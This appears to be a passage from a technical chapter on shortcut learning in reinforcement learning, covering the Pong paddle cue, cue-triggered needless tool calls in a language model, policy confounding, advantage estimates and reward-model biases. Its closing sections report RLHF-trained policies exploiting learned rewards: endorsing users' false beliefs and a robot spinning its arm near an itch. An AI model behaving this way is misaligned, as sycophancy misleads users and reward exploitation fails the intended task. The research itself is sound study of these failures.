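This is the same division of credit as in the delta rule, with salience replacing input strength. If a cross is twice as salient as red and $V$ is 5, training on red crosses gives the cross shape a value of 4 and red a value of 1. In the model, the odds of choosing one object over another grow exponentially with the difference in their values. The agent would therefore prefer a blue cross to a red ring by $e^3$, or about 20 to 1, and would seem almost completely indifferent to colour even though the cross is only twice as salient as red.

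After training on a second goal, the agents still gave some value to features that only the first goal had. The model accounts for this because training changes only the values connected with the current goal, so nothing lowers the old ones. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. This resembles the blocking that Kamin found in rats.

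The full model, which had 57 fitted parameters, predicted the preferences of 298 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents trained on one goal also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, so order matters less than the individual cases suggest. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed and used one type of network in one kind of maze, so the ranking of features may not carry over to other settings.

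### Cues from other players

Other players in a game can also provide misleading cues. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, alongside a bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When it was paired with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still followed and scored far worse than random play. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it could have detected that something was wrong. Unlike the CoinRun agent, this one came from an existing project on learning by imitation, so nobody had designed the environment to produce the failure.

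In the Atari game Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching either. The opponent's position helps the agent aim a shot past the opponent's paddle, but it doesn't affect where the ball will arrive.

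In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered this shortcut using agents whose decisions a person can read. The agents choose actions with a decision tree, based on a list of the objects on the screen and the distances between them. The Pong agent's tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This may be because the ball flickers on the screen, which could make the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

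To check this, they made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play. The scores of their readable agents and of ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. For the deep networks, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a screen with a missing paddle is unlike anything in training and might have confused them for other reasons. It still shows that they could not manage with the ball alone. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the networks had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible and did not reveal the problem.

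When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent's paddle from the inputs of their interpretable agents, the agents learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible, so the ball had provided enough information.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compares two opponents in a custom version of Pong. One always follows the ball. The other follows it only while the ball approaches and moves randomly the rest of the time. An agent trained against the second opponent never scored above 15 points in 10,000 rounds of training. The paper suggests that agents trained against the first use its paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position, and it therefore advises against using them to play people. About two years later, another group described the problem as previously unknown.

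### Features that a language model detects easily

Saying that a network learned the easier feature is useful only if someone can measure which feature is easier before training. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tried to measure this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used PPO to train it to continue the opening words of film reviews, usually with a short prefix added. The reward was higher for a positive continuation if the prompt contained a *target feature*, and for a negative one otherwise. Every training prompt with the target also contained a spurious feature, which in some runs appeared without the target too. In one task, the target was the word "film" instead of "movie" in the prefix, and the spurious feature was an "A" at the start.

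A feature is *extractable* if the model can easily detect it. Extractability is measured by training a classifier to tell which prompts contain the feature. The *minimum description length* is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help, which is small if the classifier quickly becomes accurate. The initial "A", which was the spurious feature, was easier to detect than "film", taking 113 bits rather than 174.

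*Evidence* against the spurious feature meant the share of training prompts that contained this feature but not the target. A policy that follows the spurious feature writes the wrong kind of continuation for exactly these prompts, so at a share of 5%, the shortcut fails 5% of the time. Cruz and colleagues reserved prompts with the target but not the spurious feature for testing.

With no evidence against the spurious feature, reward on test prompts with only one of the two features was higher in tasks where the target was relatively easy to detect. More evidence generally raised reward on prompts with the spurious feature alone, but it took more evidence when the target was harder to detect. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that the spurious feature was easier to detect.

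| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for spurious ÷ bits for target | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces in the opening | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High score out of 10 | The word "review" after the score | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign | Hash sign | 1.33 and 1.58 (two versions) | None |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces in the opening | 5.64 | None |

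A high reward on these prompts did not always mean that the model had learned the target. On prompts with the target alone, more evidence clearly helped only in the task with scores out of 10. In the other tasks, the model may have learned, as a separate case, to write a negative continuation when the spurious feature appears alone. In the hardest task, where the target was an even number of spaces, it seems to have ignored the target. With evidence at 50%, it wrote negative continuations even when both features were present, which was the wrong choice for only a quarter of the training prompts.

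Cruz and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a small network from scratch on strings of digits. But their natural-language results call for some caution. They discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature, which may have made the pattern look tidier. They had only six sentiment tasks, and the two at the extremes use the same pair of features with the roles reversed. Each task also had only one spurious feature, whereas real prompts have many.

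Extractability also leaves out how readily a model connects a detected feature with an action. Later work on tool use suggests that this connection can matter a great deal.

### Tags that trigger tool calls

The experiment in which tagged questions led a language model to search the web during school maths problems was one of several by Yang and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems from the DeepMath collection, using GRPO for 30 steps without a KL penalty. In each run, they added one cue to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. Three cues suggested searching: a label imitating a web index, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags. Three others suggested programming: the header of a Python notebook cell, the first line of a Python script,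 and a "code" tag.

In symbols, their definition of a spurious tool call, or shortcut, has two conditions. Let $x_c$ be the part of the question that matters, $a$ the cue, $T_s$ the tool that the cue suggests, and $R$ the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi$ has a shortcut if

$$\pi(T_s \mid x_c, a) \gg \pi(T_s \mid x_c)$$

$$P(R=1 \mid x_c, T_s) \le P(R=1 \mid x_c, T \ne T_s)$$

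The first line represents the effect of the cue, and the second represents the lack of any benefit from the tool. Yang and colleagues measured the cue's effect by asking each test question with and without the cue, then subtracting the rate of tool calls without it from the rate with it.

A model's overall accuracy is the average of its success rates with each tool, weighted by how often it uses that tool. If the model is right equally often with and without searching, changing how often it searches doesn't affect its accuracy. It could then search on every maths problem and still score the same, so neither the training reward nor a test of final answers would reveal the habit.

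All the search cues produced shortcuts when Yang and colleagues added them to the factual training questions. The table shows the resulting percentage-point increase in searches on maths problems from DeepMath and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that was not used in training.

| Cue added to factual questions | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| Answer-tag instruction | +21.7 | +9.5 |
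| Reference tag | +7.7 | +20.1 |

Adding these cues at test time changed the search rate by less than 2 points in models trained on the same questions without them. The shortcut therefore came from training with the cues.

A fall in accuracy can also overstate the increase in searches. In the run with the answer-tag instruction, the model solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems without the instruction and 81.6% with it, a fall of 11.8 points. The search rate rose by only 9.5 points, so the extra searches could not explain the whole fall even if every one had led to a wrong answer. The instruction must have also affected the answers in some other way.

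The programming cues had almost no effect when Yang and colleagues put them in the maths problems. The script line caused the largest increase in Python calls on factual questions, 5.2 points, but its effect was almost as strong in models trained without cues. When the researchers swapped the cues, programming cues in the factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and search cues in the maths problems increased needless Python calls by at most 2.2 points.

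### Does competence create the shortcut?

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model must become competent with a tool before it can associate a cue with that tool. They point out that accuracy on the factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on the maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. On this account, the model learned to search and therefore picked up the search shortcut, but never properly learned to use Python.

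But flat accuracy does not mean the model was bad at maths. Before training, it already solved around 55% to 58% of the DeepMath test problems, compared with about 25% of the factual test questions in most conditions. After training, it scored around 55% on both, yet only the factual questions produced a shortcut. The two differ in how much room the model had to improve during training.

The covariance rule suggests a more specific explanation. If searching greatly improved the chance of answering a factual question correctly, the updates would have strongly reinforced searching when the cue was present. If Python made little difference on the maths problems, the updates would have done little to reinforce Python calls, with or without a cue. A model could then use a tool very well without developing a shortcut, because training no longer reinforced using it. This is easy to test by comparing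 the rewards of maths responses with and without Python calls during training.

When the cues were swapped, the programming cues accompanied successful searches as regularly as the search cues had, and the model learned to search equally well, but the shortcuts were much weaker. Competence with the tool is therefore not enough to produce a strong shortcut. A strong shortcut also seems to require an existing association between the cue and the tool, presumably from the model's earlier training on text. Ease of detection cannot explain the difference, since a "code" tag should be about as easy to detect as a "reference" tag.

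The claim that competence is necessary rests on the comparison between searching and Python. The two also differ in the kind of question, the length of the reasoning, the usefulness of the tool and the room for improvement, any of which could explain the result. Three search cues gave the same result, so the contrast is less likely to be a fluke of one run, but all three differ from Python in these same ways. A better test would use one tool and vary how well the model learns it, for instance by training with Python on easier and harder maths problems and checking whether the shortcut appears as accuracy rises.

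### How many counterexamples it takes

Yang and colleagues also varied what share of the training questions with the answer-tag instruction were factual. At 100%, the instruction raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. At 90% and 80%, the increase was still about 12 points. It disappeared at 70% and was no more than 2.1 points at 60% and 50%. On GSM8K, the increase also dropped sharply between 80% and 70%. They ran each level only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain, and nobody has shown that other cues have the same threshold.

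A shortcut that survives when a fifth of the examples contradict it looks much more persistent than the one in CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference. The amount of reward lost by following the shortcut may explain part of the contrast. An agent that runs past the coin loses all 10 points, so each such level discourages the habit. A needless search often loses no reward, so a maths problem with the cue does little to discourage it. The difference in lost reward does not explain the sudden drop at 70%, and the experiments also differ in the number and difficulty of their examples.

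### Charging for unnecessary calls

If unnecessary tool calls persist because they carry no penalty, an obvious remedy is to penalize them. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each call was necessary. They gave it the question, the tool's name and the input that the model being trained had sent to the tool. A call counted as necessary only if a competent model could not answer the question without that tool. Each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5, so a correct answer received 0.5 instead of 1 with one such call and 0 with two.

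The penalty almost eliminated the shortcuts, reducing searches to 0.3% or less on both sets of maths problems, with and without the cues. Accuracy did not fall. On GSM8K problems with the web-index label, it was 92.8% with the penalty and 83.0% when the model trained with the label but without the penalty.

It is unclear why the penalty worked so well, because the training data never contained a maths problem with a search cue, so the penalty never applied to the behaviour that the test measured. Penalising searches on ordinary maths problems may have taught the model that maths does not need searching, and this rule may have outweighed the cue. The judge may also have penalised searches on factual questions that a competent model could answer from memory. The model would then sometimes have been penalised for searching when the cue was present, which would push it to decide based on the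 question itself.

The remedy depends on a judge that can recognise when a tool is unnecessary. This is easy for a web search on a school maths problem, but harder when a model might reasonably check a fact it half remembers. A judge that was too strict would discourage useful searches, and this problem cannot be detected from accuracy on maths. Testing the penalised model on factual questions that require a search would show whether it still searches when it needs to.

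## Correlations the agent's own policy creates

An agent can pick up a misleading correlation even if its environment contains none, because its behaviour determines what it sees. Early in training, it tries many actions and reaches each place by many routes. As its policy settles, it repeats the same few routes, and whatever it observes along them comes to predict reward. The level generator created the correlation in CoinRun by putting the coin by the wall, but here the agent creates it, and it disappears as soon as the agent behaves differently. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*.

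Suau and colleagues give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It normally reaches the coffee machine by a corridor, because the way through the printer room is longer, so in its experience it is only in the printer room when someone has ordered copies. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with copies instead of coffee. That route was available throughout training, but the robot had stopped using it. They call coping with such routes *out-of-trajectory generalization*, to distinguish it from coping with a new environment.

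### The Frozen T-Maze

Their main experiment uses a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal of that colour, loses 1 point for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 points for every step. It sees its location at every step but the signal only in the first cell, so its network also receives a stack of recent observations as memory.

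While the agent still moves at random, it can be anywhere in the maze after either signal, and it has to remember the colour to choose the right goal. A trained agent goes up after green and down after purple, then heads right, so its location is enough to identify the signal. "Go to the goal that matches the signal" and "keep following this path" then earn the same reward. The second rule works only because the two paths share no cells. The maze has other shortest paths that overlap, and an agent that varied its route among them would still need to remember the signal.

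Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and then tested them with ice in the middle of the maze, which made them slide from the upper path to the lower one or the reverse. An agent that remembers a green signal can walk back up after sliding down, but one that relies on its location continues to the purple goal and gets −1 instead of +1. The return in the icy maze, averaged over 10 runs, at first rose along with the return in the original maze. It then fell as the agents committed to their preferred paths, because they could no longer choose the correct goal after a slide.

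The agents seem to have failed on the ice because they had stopped using the signal near the goals, rather than because the maze was unfamiliar. The ice only forces moves that were possible in the original maze, such as going down twice. In a second test, Suau and colleagues swapped the colour in the agent's memory, left everything else alone, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top right cell, near the goals. By 100,000 steps, that effect had vanished, and the signal mattered only at the start of the maze.

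The agent stopped using the signal even though the reward did not penalise remembering it. Suau and colleagues suggest that it forgot because, once an agent repeats the same paths, its training data no longer contain cases where the signal and the location disagree. The network can then drift towards the location, which is easier to use because it is in the latest observation, while the signal lies several steps back.

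### Enough information for one policy

A *representation* is the part of a situation that the agent takes into account. It is *Markov* if it contains everything needed to predict the next reward and the next representation, whatever the agent has done before. In the maze, the smallest Markov representation is the signal and the current location. A *policy-Markov* representation only needs to predict correctly in the situations the agent reaches under one policy. For the trained agent, location alone is enough after the first move.

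Formally, let $s$ be the full situation, including the history if the agent needs it, and let $\Phi(s)$ be the variables that the representation keeps. $T(s'' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s''$, and $\{s'\}^{\Phi}$ is the set of situations that look the same as $s'$ under $\Phi$. The representation is Markov if, for all situations and actions,

$$R(s,a) = R(\Phi(s),a)$$

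$$\sum_{s'' \in \{s'\}^{\Phi}} T(s'' \mid s,a) = \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s),a)$$

A policy-Markov representation satisfies the same two equations, but only for situations the policy $\pi$ reaches and actions it might take there, with the right-hand sides calculated under $\pi$.

The definition of policy confounding uses Pearl's do-operator. A policy confounds a representation if, for some situation and action,

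$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the corresponding inequality holds for the probabilities of the next representation. The left side uses only the situations that the policy visits, while the right side allows every situation with the same $\Phi(s)$. When the trained agent arrives at the green goal, the reward is always +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone places the agent at the green goal, the reward can be +1 or −1.

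Suau and colleagues prove that if a policy-Markov representation can leave out variables that the smallest Markov representation needs, the policy has confounded it. Without confounding, observing and intervening would give the same results everywhere, so the smaller representation would satisfy the Markov equations in every situation. It would then be Markov, which contradicts the assumption that the larger one is the smallest possible Markov representation.

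The red tile in the key room was an irrelevant feature that the agent might use. In the Frozen T-Maze, location does matter for reward, but the agent mistakenly treats it as a substitute for the signal. Policy confounding can also make an irrelevant variable useful. If an agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, its location depends only on the elapsed time, so it can choose its actions by the time alone. After one delay, it would take every later action in the wrong place.

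### Timers, memorised moves and postures

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with rewards for moving forward. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent highlighted the scoreboard, which includes a timer. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are fairly convincing. But they are only about 10%, so the scoreboard was a small part of why these agents did much worse on new levels.

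*Observational overfitting* is their term for relying on parts of an observation that are irrelevant to how the environment works. The maps also highlighted clouds, which move backwards as Sonic moves forwards. Suau and colleagues treat the policy as the confounder for both the timer and the clouds, but the clouds are a less clear case. The timer indicates Sonic's position only if the agent always runs at the same pace. The background scrolls with Sonic however the agent plays, so part of the clouds' correlation with his position comes from the game.

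Song and colleagues also studied a linear control problem in which the policy received the state twice, once as 100 inputs in a form shared by all levels and once as 1,000 inputs in a form specific to each level. With a single training level, a policy could put any share of its weight on the level-specific copy and perform equally well on that level. For a one-step version, they showed that gradient descent cannot remove the weight on the level-specific copy. In simulations, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs and shrank when they added layers or made them wider.

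Atari games allow an even simpler shortcut. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that in almost all of these games, the same actions always produce the same result. An algorithm called the Brute exploited this by memorising good sequences of actions and ignoring the screen. The paper proposed *sticky actions*, which sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the new one. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a version in which this happens 25% of the time. A memorised sequence soon goes wrong, but an agent that watches the screen can recover.

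Agents that control simulated robots can depend on their own way of moving. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents in four environments, 10 for each combination of environment and algorithm, then started each agent from the middle of other agents' successful runs. On a humanoid robot, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests but 81.6% of starts from other PPO agents' runs. The agents usually kept their balance by holding the upper body in a fixed posture, which differed between agents, so an agent taking over had to change posture without falling. On a four-legged robot that was easier to balance, PPO agents failed in only 3.5% of these starts.

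Suau and colleagues interpret this as a simple form of policy confounding, in which the agent uses its posture to choose its next action. But the agents may never have practised recovering from unfamiliar postures, which could also explain the high failure rate. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to show that an agent ignores something it needs, as the maze experiment did by swapping the signal.

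### How subtracting the average weakens the habit

Policy-gradient methods usually multiply each update by the advantage, which is the return minus its average. Suau (2025) argues in *Breaking Habits* that this already counteracts policy confounding, and compares it with multiplying by the return itself, or Q-value.

One of his tasks, Key2Door, is a corridor with locations numbered 0 to 6, a key near the left end and a door at the right end. The agent sees its location and whether it has the key, and it can move left or right. It earns 1 point for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without, and it loses 0.01 per step. In training it starts at location 2, goes left for the key, and then heads right. A competent agent therefore always has the key from location 3 onwards. For the test, Suau started the agent at location 6 without the key. An agent that relies on location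 goes straight to the door and earns nothing.

Suppose an agent at location 6 has the key on 95% of its visits and moves right almost every time. Ignoring step penalties, its return is 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the average is 0.95. The advantage of moving right is 0.05 with the key and −0.95 without it. Weighted by frequency, these are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.05 × (−0.95) = −0.0475, which cancel. Training on advantages therefore does not strengthen a rule of moving right at location 6 whether or not the agent has the key.

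With raw returns, visits without the key contribute nothing and visits with it contribute 0.95, so no update weakens the habit. In a network with one weight for being at location 6 and another for having the key, both of which encourage moving right, raw returns raise both weights by the same amount. Advantages initially leave the location weight unchanged and raise the key weight by 0.0475. As the agent becomes more certain of its action when it has the key, the updates from those visits shrink. The updates from visits without the key then dominate and lower the location weight, which must happen for the agent to learn to turn back.

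Suau's Theorem 1 generalises the arithmetic:

$$A_{\Phi}^{\pi}(s,a) = \big(1 - P^{\pi}(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from action $a$ in the full situation $s$. $P^{\pi}(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ is how often that combination of situation and action occurs among the cases that look the same under $\Phi$, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average return of the other combinations. In the example, $\Phi$ keeps only the location. Moving right with the key has an advantage of (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0) = 0.05, and moving right without it has an advantage of (1 − 0.05) × (0 − 1) = −0.95. Rarer combinations thus get advantages that are larger in magnitude.

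To prove the theorem, write the average return as $P$ times the combination's return plus $(1-P)$ times the average of the rest, then subtract it from the combination's return. The same formula holds for any number compared with an average that includes it, so the theorem does not show that an agent will learn causes. That claim depends on how training samples its data.

Suau calculated the advantages at location 6 for policies that choose the best action with different probabilities. In every row of the table, the raw return from moving right is 1 with the key and 0 without it.

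| Probability of best action | Visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with key | Advantage of moving right without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 93.1% | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 99.7% | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits to location 6, so moving right there usually succeeds. The agent still arrives without the key often enough to learn that the key matters. As the policy improves, visits without the key almost disappear, but each routine success has less influence on training because its advantage falls from 0.305 to 0.006. Later training therefore changes little of what the agent learned earlier. If training uses raw returns instead of advantages, each routine success keeps a weight of 1.

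### Tests of the advantage

Suau trained agents with REINFORCE and PPO on Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, using 10 random seeds. In Diversion, the agent sees its row and column in a grid, but it can learn to ignore the row because its usual path stays in the top one. A diversion at test time forces it into the bottom row. In all three tasks, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both training and testing, while those trained on Q-values did badly in testing. REINFORCE gave similar results. The agents trained on Q-values had also become less sensitive to the variable they needed, such as the key.

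PPO had failed in the earlier maze experiment even though it uses advantages by default. Suau suspected *advantage normalization*, a common step that rescales the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In Key2Door, PPO agents trained with this step did poorly in the test, while those trained without it did well.

Suau attributes the damage to normalization removing the scaling in Theorem 1, but dividing every advantage by the same number does not change the ratios between them. In the 95% example, the standard deviation is about 0.22, so 0.05 becomes 0.23 and −0.95 becomes −4.36, which is still 19 times as large in magnitude. The damage more likely comes from batches that contain only routine successes. Their advantages are all close to zero, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies the small differences between them, so the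 agent keeps making large updates when it has almost nothing left to learn. GRPO also divides by a standard deviation, but Suau did not test it.

Larger batches improved the test results of agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, presumably because each batch was more likely to include rare cases. Larger batches made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

Advantages may help by preventing the correlation from forming, as well as by giving more weight to the cases that contradict it. In that maze, agents trained on Q-values came to use one fixed path for each signal, while agents trained on advantages kept using several equally short paths, so their location never fully revealed the signal. With raw returns, any action that leads to a positive return becomes more likely, even if an alternative is just as good, so the agent tends to commit to whichever path it happens to take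 first. The experiments do not show how much each effect contributes.

### What the advantage cannot correct

Subtracting the average does not change the exact policy gradient. Suppose that an agent moves right with probability $p$. Each sampled move to the right pushes the logit for moving right up by $1-p$ times the return, and each move to the left pushes it down by $p$ times the return. Subtracting a constant $b$ from every return changes the expected push by

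$$-b\,\big[p(1-p) - (1-p)p\big] = 0$$

With unlimited samples, raw returns and advantages would therefore give the same update, so any benefit from using advantages must come from having limited samples. If $p$ is 0.99, a batch with 32 visits to a location has a 72% chance of including no moves to the left. With raw returns, such a batch can only reinforce moving right. Other batches correct this on average, but each one-sided batch makes moves to the left rarer. The agent can end up moving left so rarely that it would need an impractical number of samples to recover.

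The advantage also cannot correct for situations that the agent never visits. If the agent always has the key at location 6 and always moves right, the average return there is 1 and the advantage is 0, so the update teaches it neither to ignore the key nor what to do without it. What the agent would do without the key depends on what it learned earlier or at other locations.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the return depends on the full situation, as it does when the agent measures it from actual rollouts, and that the average depends only on the representation. If the same network estimates both and ignores the key, the two estimates contain the same error and the theorem no longer applies in this form. All three tasks were simple ones built to expose the problem, so Suau draws no conclusions about complex environments.

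### Older data and exploration

PPO is an *on-policy* method, so it learns only from rollouts by the current policy or a very recent version of it. An *off-policy* method can also learn from data that other policies produced. DQN, for example, stores experiences in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. In the Frozen T-Maze, the buffer can include early episodes in which the agent wandered onto the upper path after a purple signal. These episodes show that location does not determine which goal gives the reward.

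Suau and colleagues found that DQN continued to do well in the test versions of all three tasks long after it had found the best policy. Its return was lower in the tests only because the shortest path was longer and each step carried a penalty. When they reduced the replay buffer from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN also started to fail in the icy maze.

The timing helps explain the difference. DQN's rate of random actions fell from 100% to zero over the first 20,000 steps, and a full buffer discards its oldest experiences first. A buffer that holds 10,000 experiences has lost all the random actions by step 30,000, but one that holds 100,000 keeps some until step 120,000. In a longer run, a large buffer might therefore only delay the problem.

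Old data can also introduce misleading correlations. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) points out that experiences from an old policy may not reflect the situations the new policy will meet, so they can suggest false links between actions and outcomes. Mixing data from different policies does not remove a correlation that appears under all of them. In a toy problem in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025), one variable seemed to affect reward but did not. SAC, an off-policy method, learned to rely on it and did worse when the researchers held it at zero. In the experiment by Lan and colleagues, SAC agents controlling the humanoid robot failed in 38.0% of tests that started from states in other SAC agents' runs, compared with 0.92% of ordinary tests. The 38.0% failure rate was still less than half of PPO's.

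Random actions can supply the missing cases during training. When Suau and colleagues kept 10% of DQN's actions random, it coped with the icy maze even with the small buffer. PPO also did well there when random actions replaced 20% of its choices. Neither change solved the original version of Key2Door. The likely reason is that the agent must make several wrong moves in a row to reach location 6 without the key. With two possible actions, replacing 20% of choices at random sends the agent the wrong way only 10% of the time. At that rate, it lacks the key on about one visit in a thousand, as the last row of the table from Suau's later version shows. More randomness would produce more visits without the key, but it can be dangerous for a real robot and can change which policy is best. For example, an agent whose steps are sometimes random should keep further from a cliff edge than one with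 full control.

Starting training episodes from useful states avoids waiting for the agent to reach them by chance. Lan and colleagues sometimes started SAC's episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in training. In most settings, this cut its failure rate when taking over from other agents to less than a third. The method needed no extra interaction with the environment and did not reduce performance in ordinary tests. However, it requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and it covers only states the agent has already reached.

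## Correlations learned by the reward model

A reward model learns from human choices between responses, so features that merely correlated with those choices can raise the scores it gives. Better credit assignment in the policy would not remove this error, because it arises earlier, when the reward model is trained.

### From comparisons to a score

A rater reads a prompt $x$ with two responses and chooses one. The reward model gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the model predicts the rater's choice with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the average negative logarithm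 of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose that the score includes a term $w f(y)$, where $f$ measures length. A step of gradient descent changes the weight $w$ in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)\,\big(f(y_w) - f(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's actual choice. The weight on length grows if preferred responses tend to be longer, whether raters liked the length itself or something that came with it. Pairs that the model already predicts confidently have little effect on the weight. Bullet points and a warm tone gain weight in the same way.

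### When the longer answer usually wins

A reward model whose only input is length gives the longer answer a bonus $w$ and predicts that raters will prefer it with probability $\sigma(w)$. If raters preferred the longer answer in 70% of pairs, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(w) = 0.7$, so $w = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A policy that follows the exponential formula from earlier then multiplies the odds of producing the longer of two equally good answers by 2.3 at $\eta = 1$ and by 69 at $\eta = 5$.

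A reward model that judges quality can still learn to reward length if its quality estimates are imperfect. Suppose raters ignore length and choose the better answer 90% of the time, and the longer answer is better in 75% of pairs. Raters then choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. A model that always identified the better answer would give quality a weight of ln 9, about 2.2, and length no weight. But a real reward model has to estimate quality from the text. If its estimate picks the better answer only 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to length, the best-fitting weights are 0.94 for the estimate and 0.71 for length.

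| How often the quality estimate is right | Weight on quality estimate | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 1.69 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 2.20 | 0 |

These are the weights with unlimited data, so more comparisons of the same kind would not shrink them. Length keeps its weight because it helps to correct the estimate. When the estimate is higher for the longer answer, that answer is better 92% of the time, compared with 57% when the estimate is higher for the shorter one. The length bonus is correct for predicting which of two existing answers a rater will choose, but it becomes an error when a policy can lengthen an answer without improving it.

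Testing accuracy on unseen pairs would not reveal the problem. In the 80% row, the estimate has a larger weight than length, so length never changes which answer the model ranks first. Accuracy is 74% with or without the length bonus.

### How optimisation magnifies a bias towards agreement

Agreement with the user can gain weight in the same way as length. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of human preference data, in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to win. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a policy optimises a reward fitted to such data. The covariance rule gave the rate at which a feature's frequency changes. They give the total change under the same formula, starting from the original policy:

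$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[f] - \mathbb{E}_0[f] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_0\big(f, e^{\eta r}\big)}{Z(\eta)}$$

For light training, this reduces to whether agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. With heavier training, the exponential gives most of the influence to the highest scores, and the answer can reverse. Suppose half of a model's responses endorse a user's false belief and the other half correct it. The corrections all score 0.5, while 90% of the endorsements score 0 and 10% score 3. The endorsements average 0.3, so a developer who compared only the averages would expect them to become less common. They do fall slightly at $\eta = 0.25$, to 49.5% of responses, but they rise to 64% at $\eta = 1$ and 94% at $\eta = 2$.

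As in the covariance rule, the change in how often a model endorses a particular falsehood is proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q is the original frequency of endorsement, so the change is small if the model almost never endorsed it. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues often found score gaps between agreeing and correcting responses, and these gaps predicted the direction in which behaviour changed.

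### Robots trained on learned rewards

Experiments by Tien and colleagues, first posted in 2022, show that a reward model can learn spurious correlations even without prejudiced raters. A program generated the preferences from a known true reward. The tasks included reaching, feeding, and using a robot to scratch an itch on a person's arm. In the scratching task, the reward model ranked 92.8% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in only 1.3% of attempts, against 97.0% for a policy trained on the true reward. The robot kept the end of its arm near the itch and turned the last section in circles, because the reward model had given too much weight to the movements of two joints.

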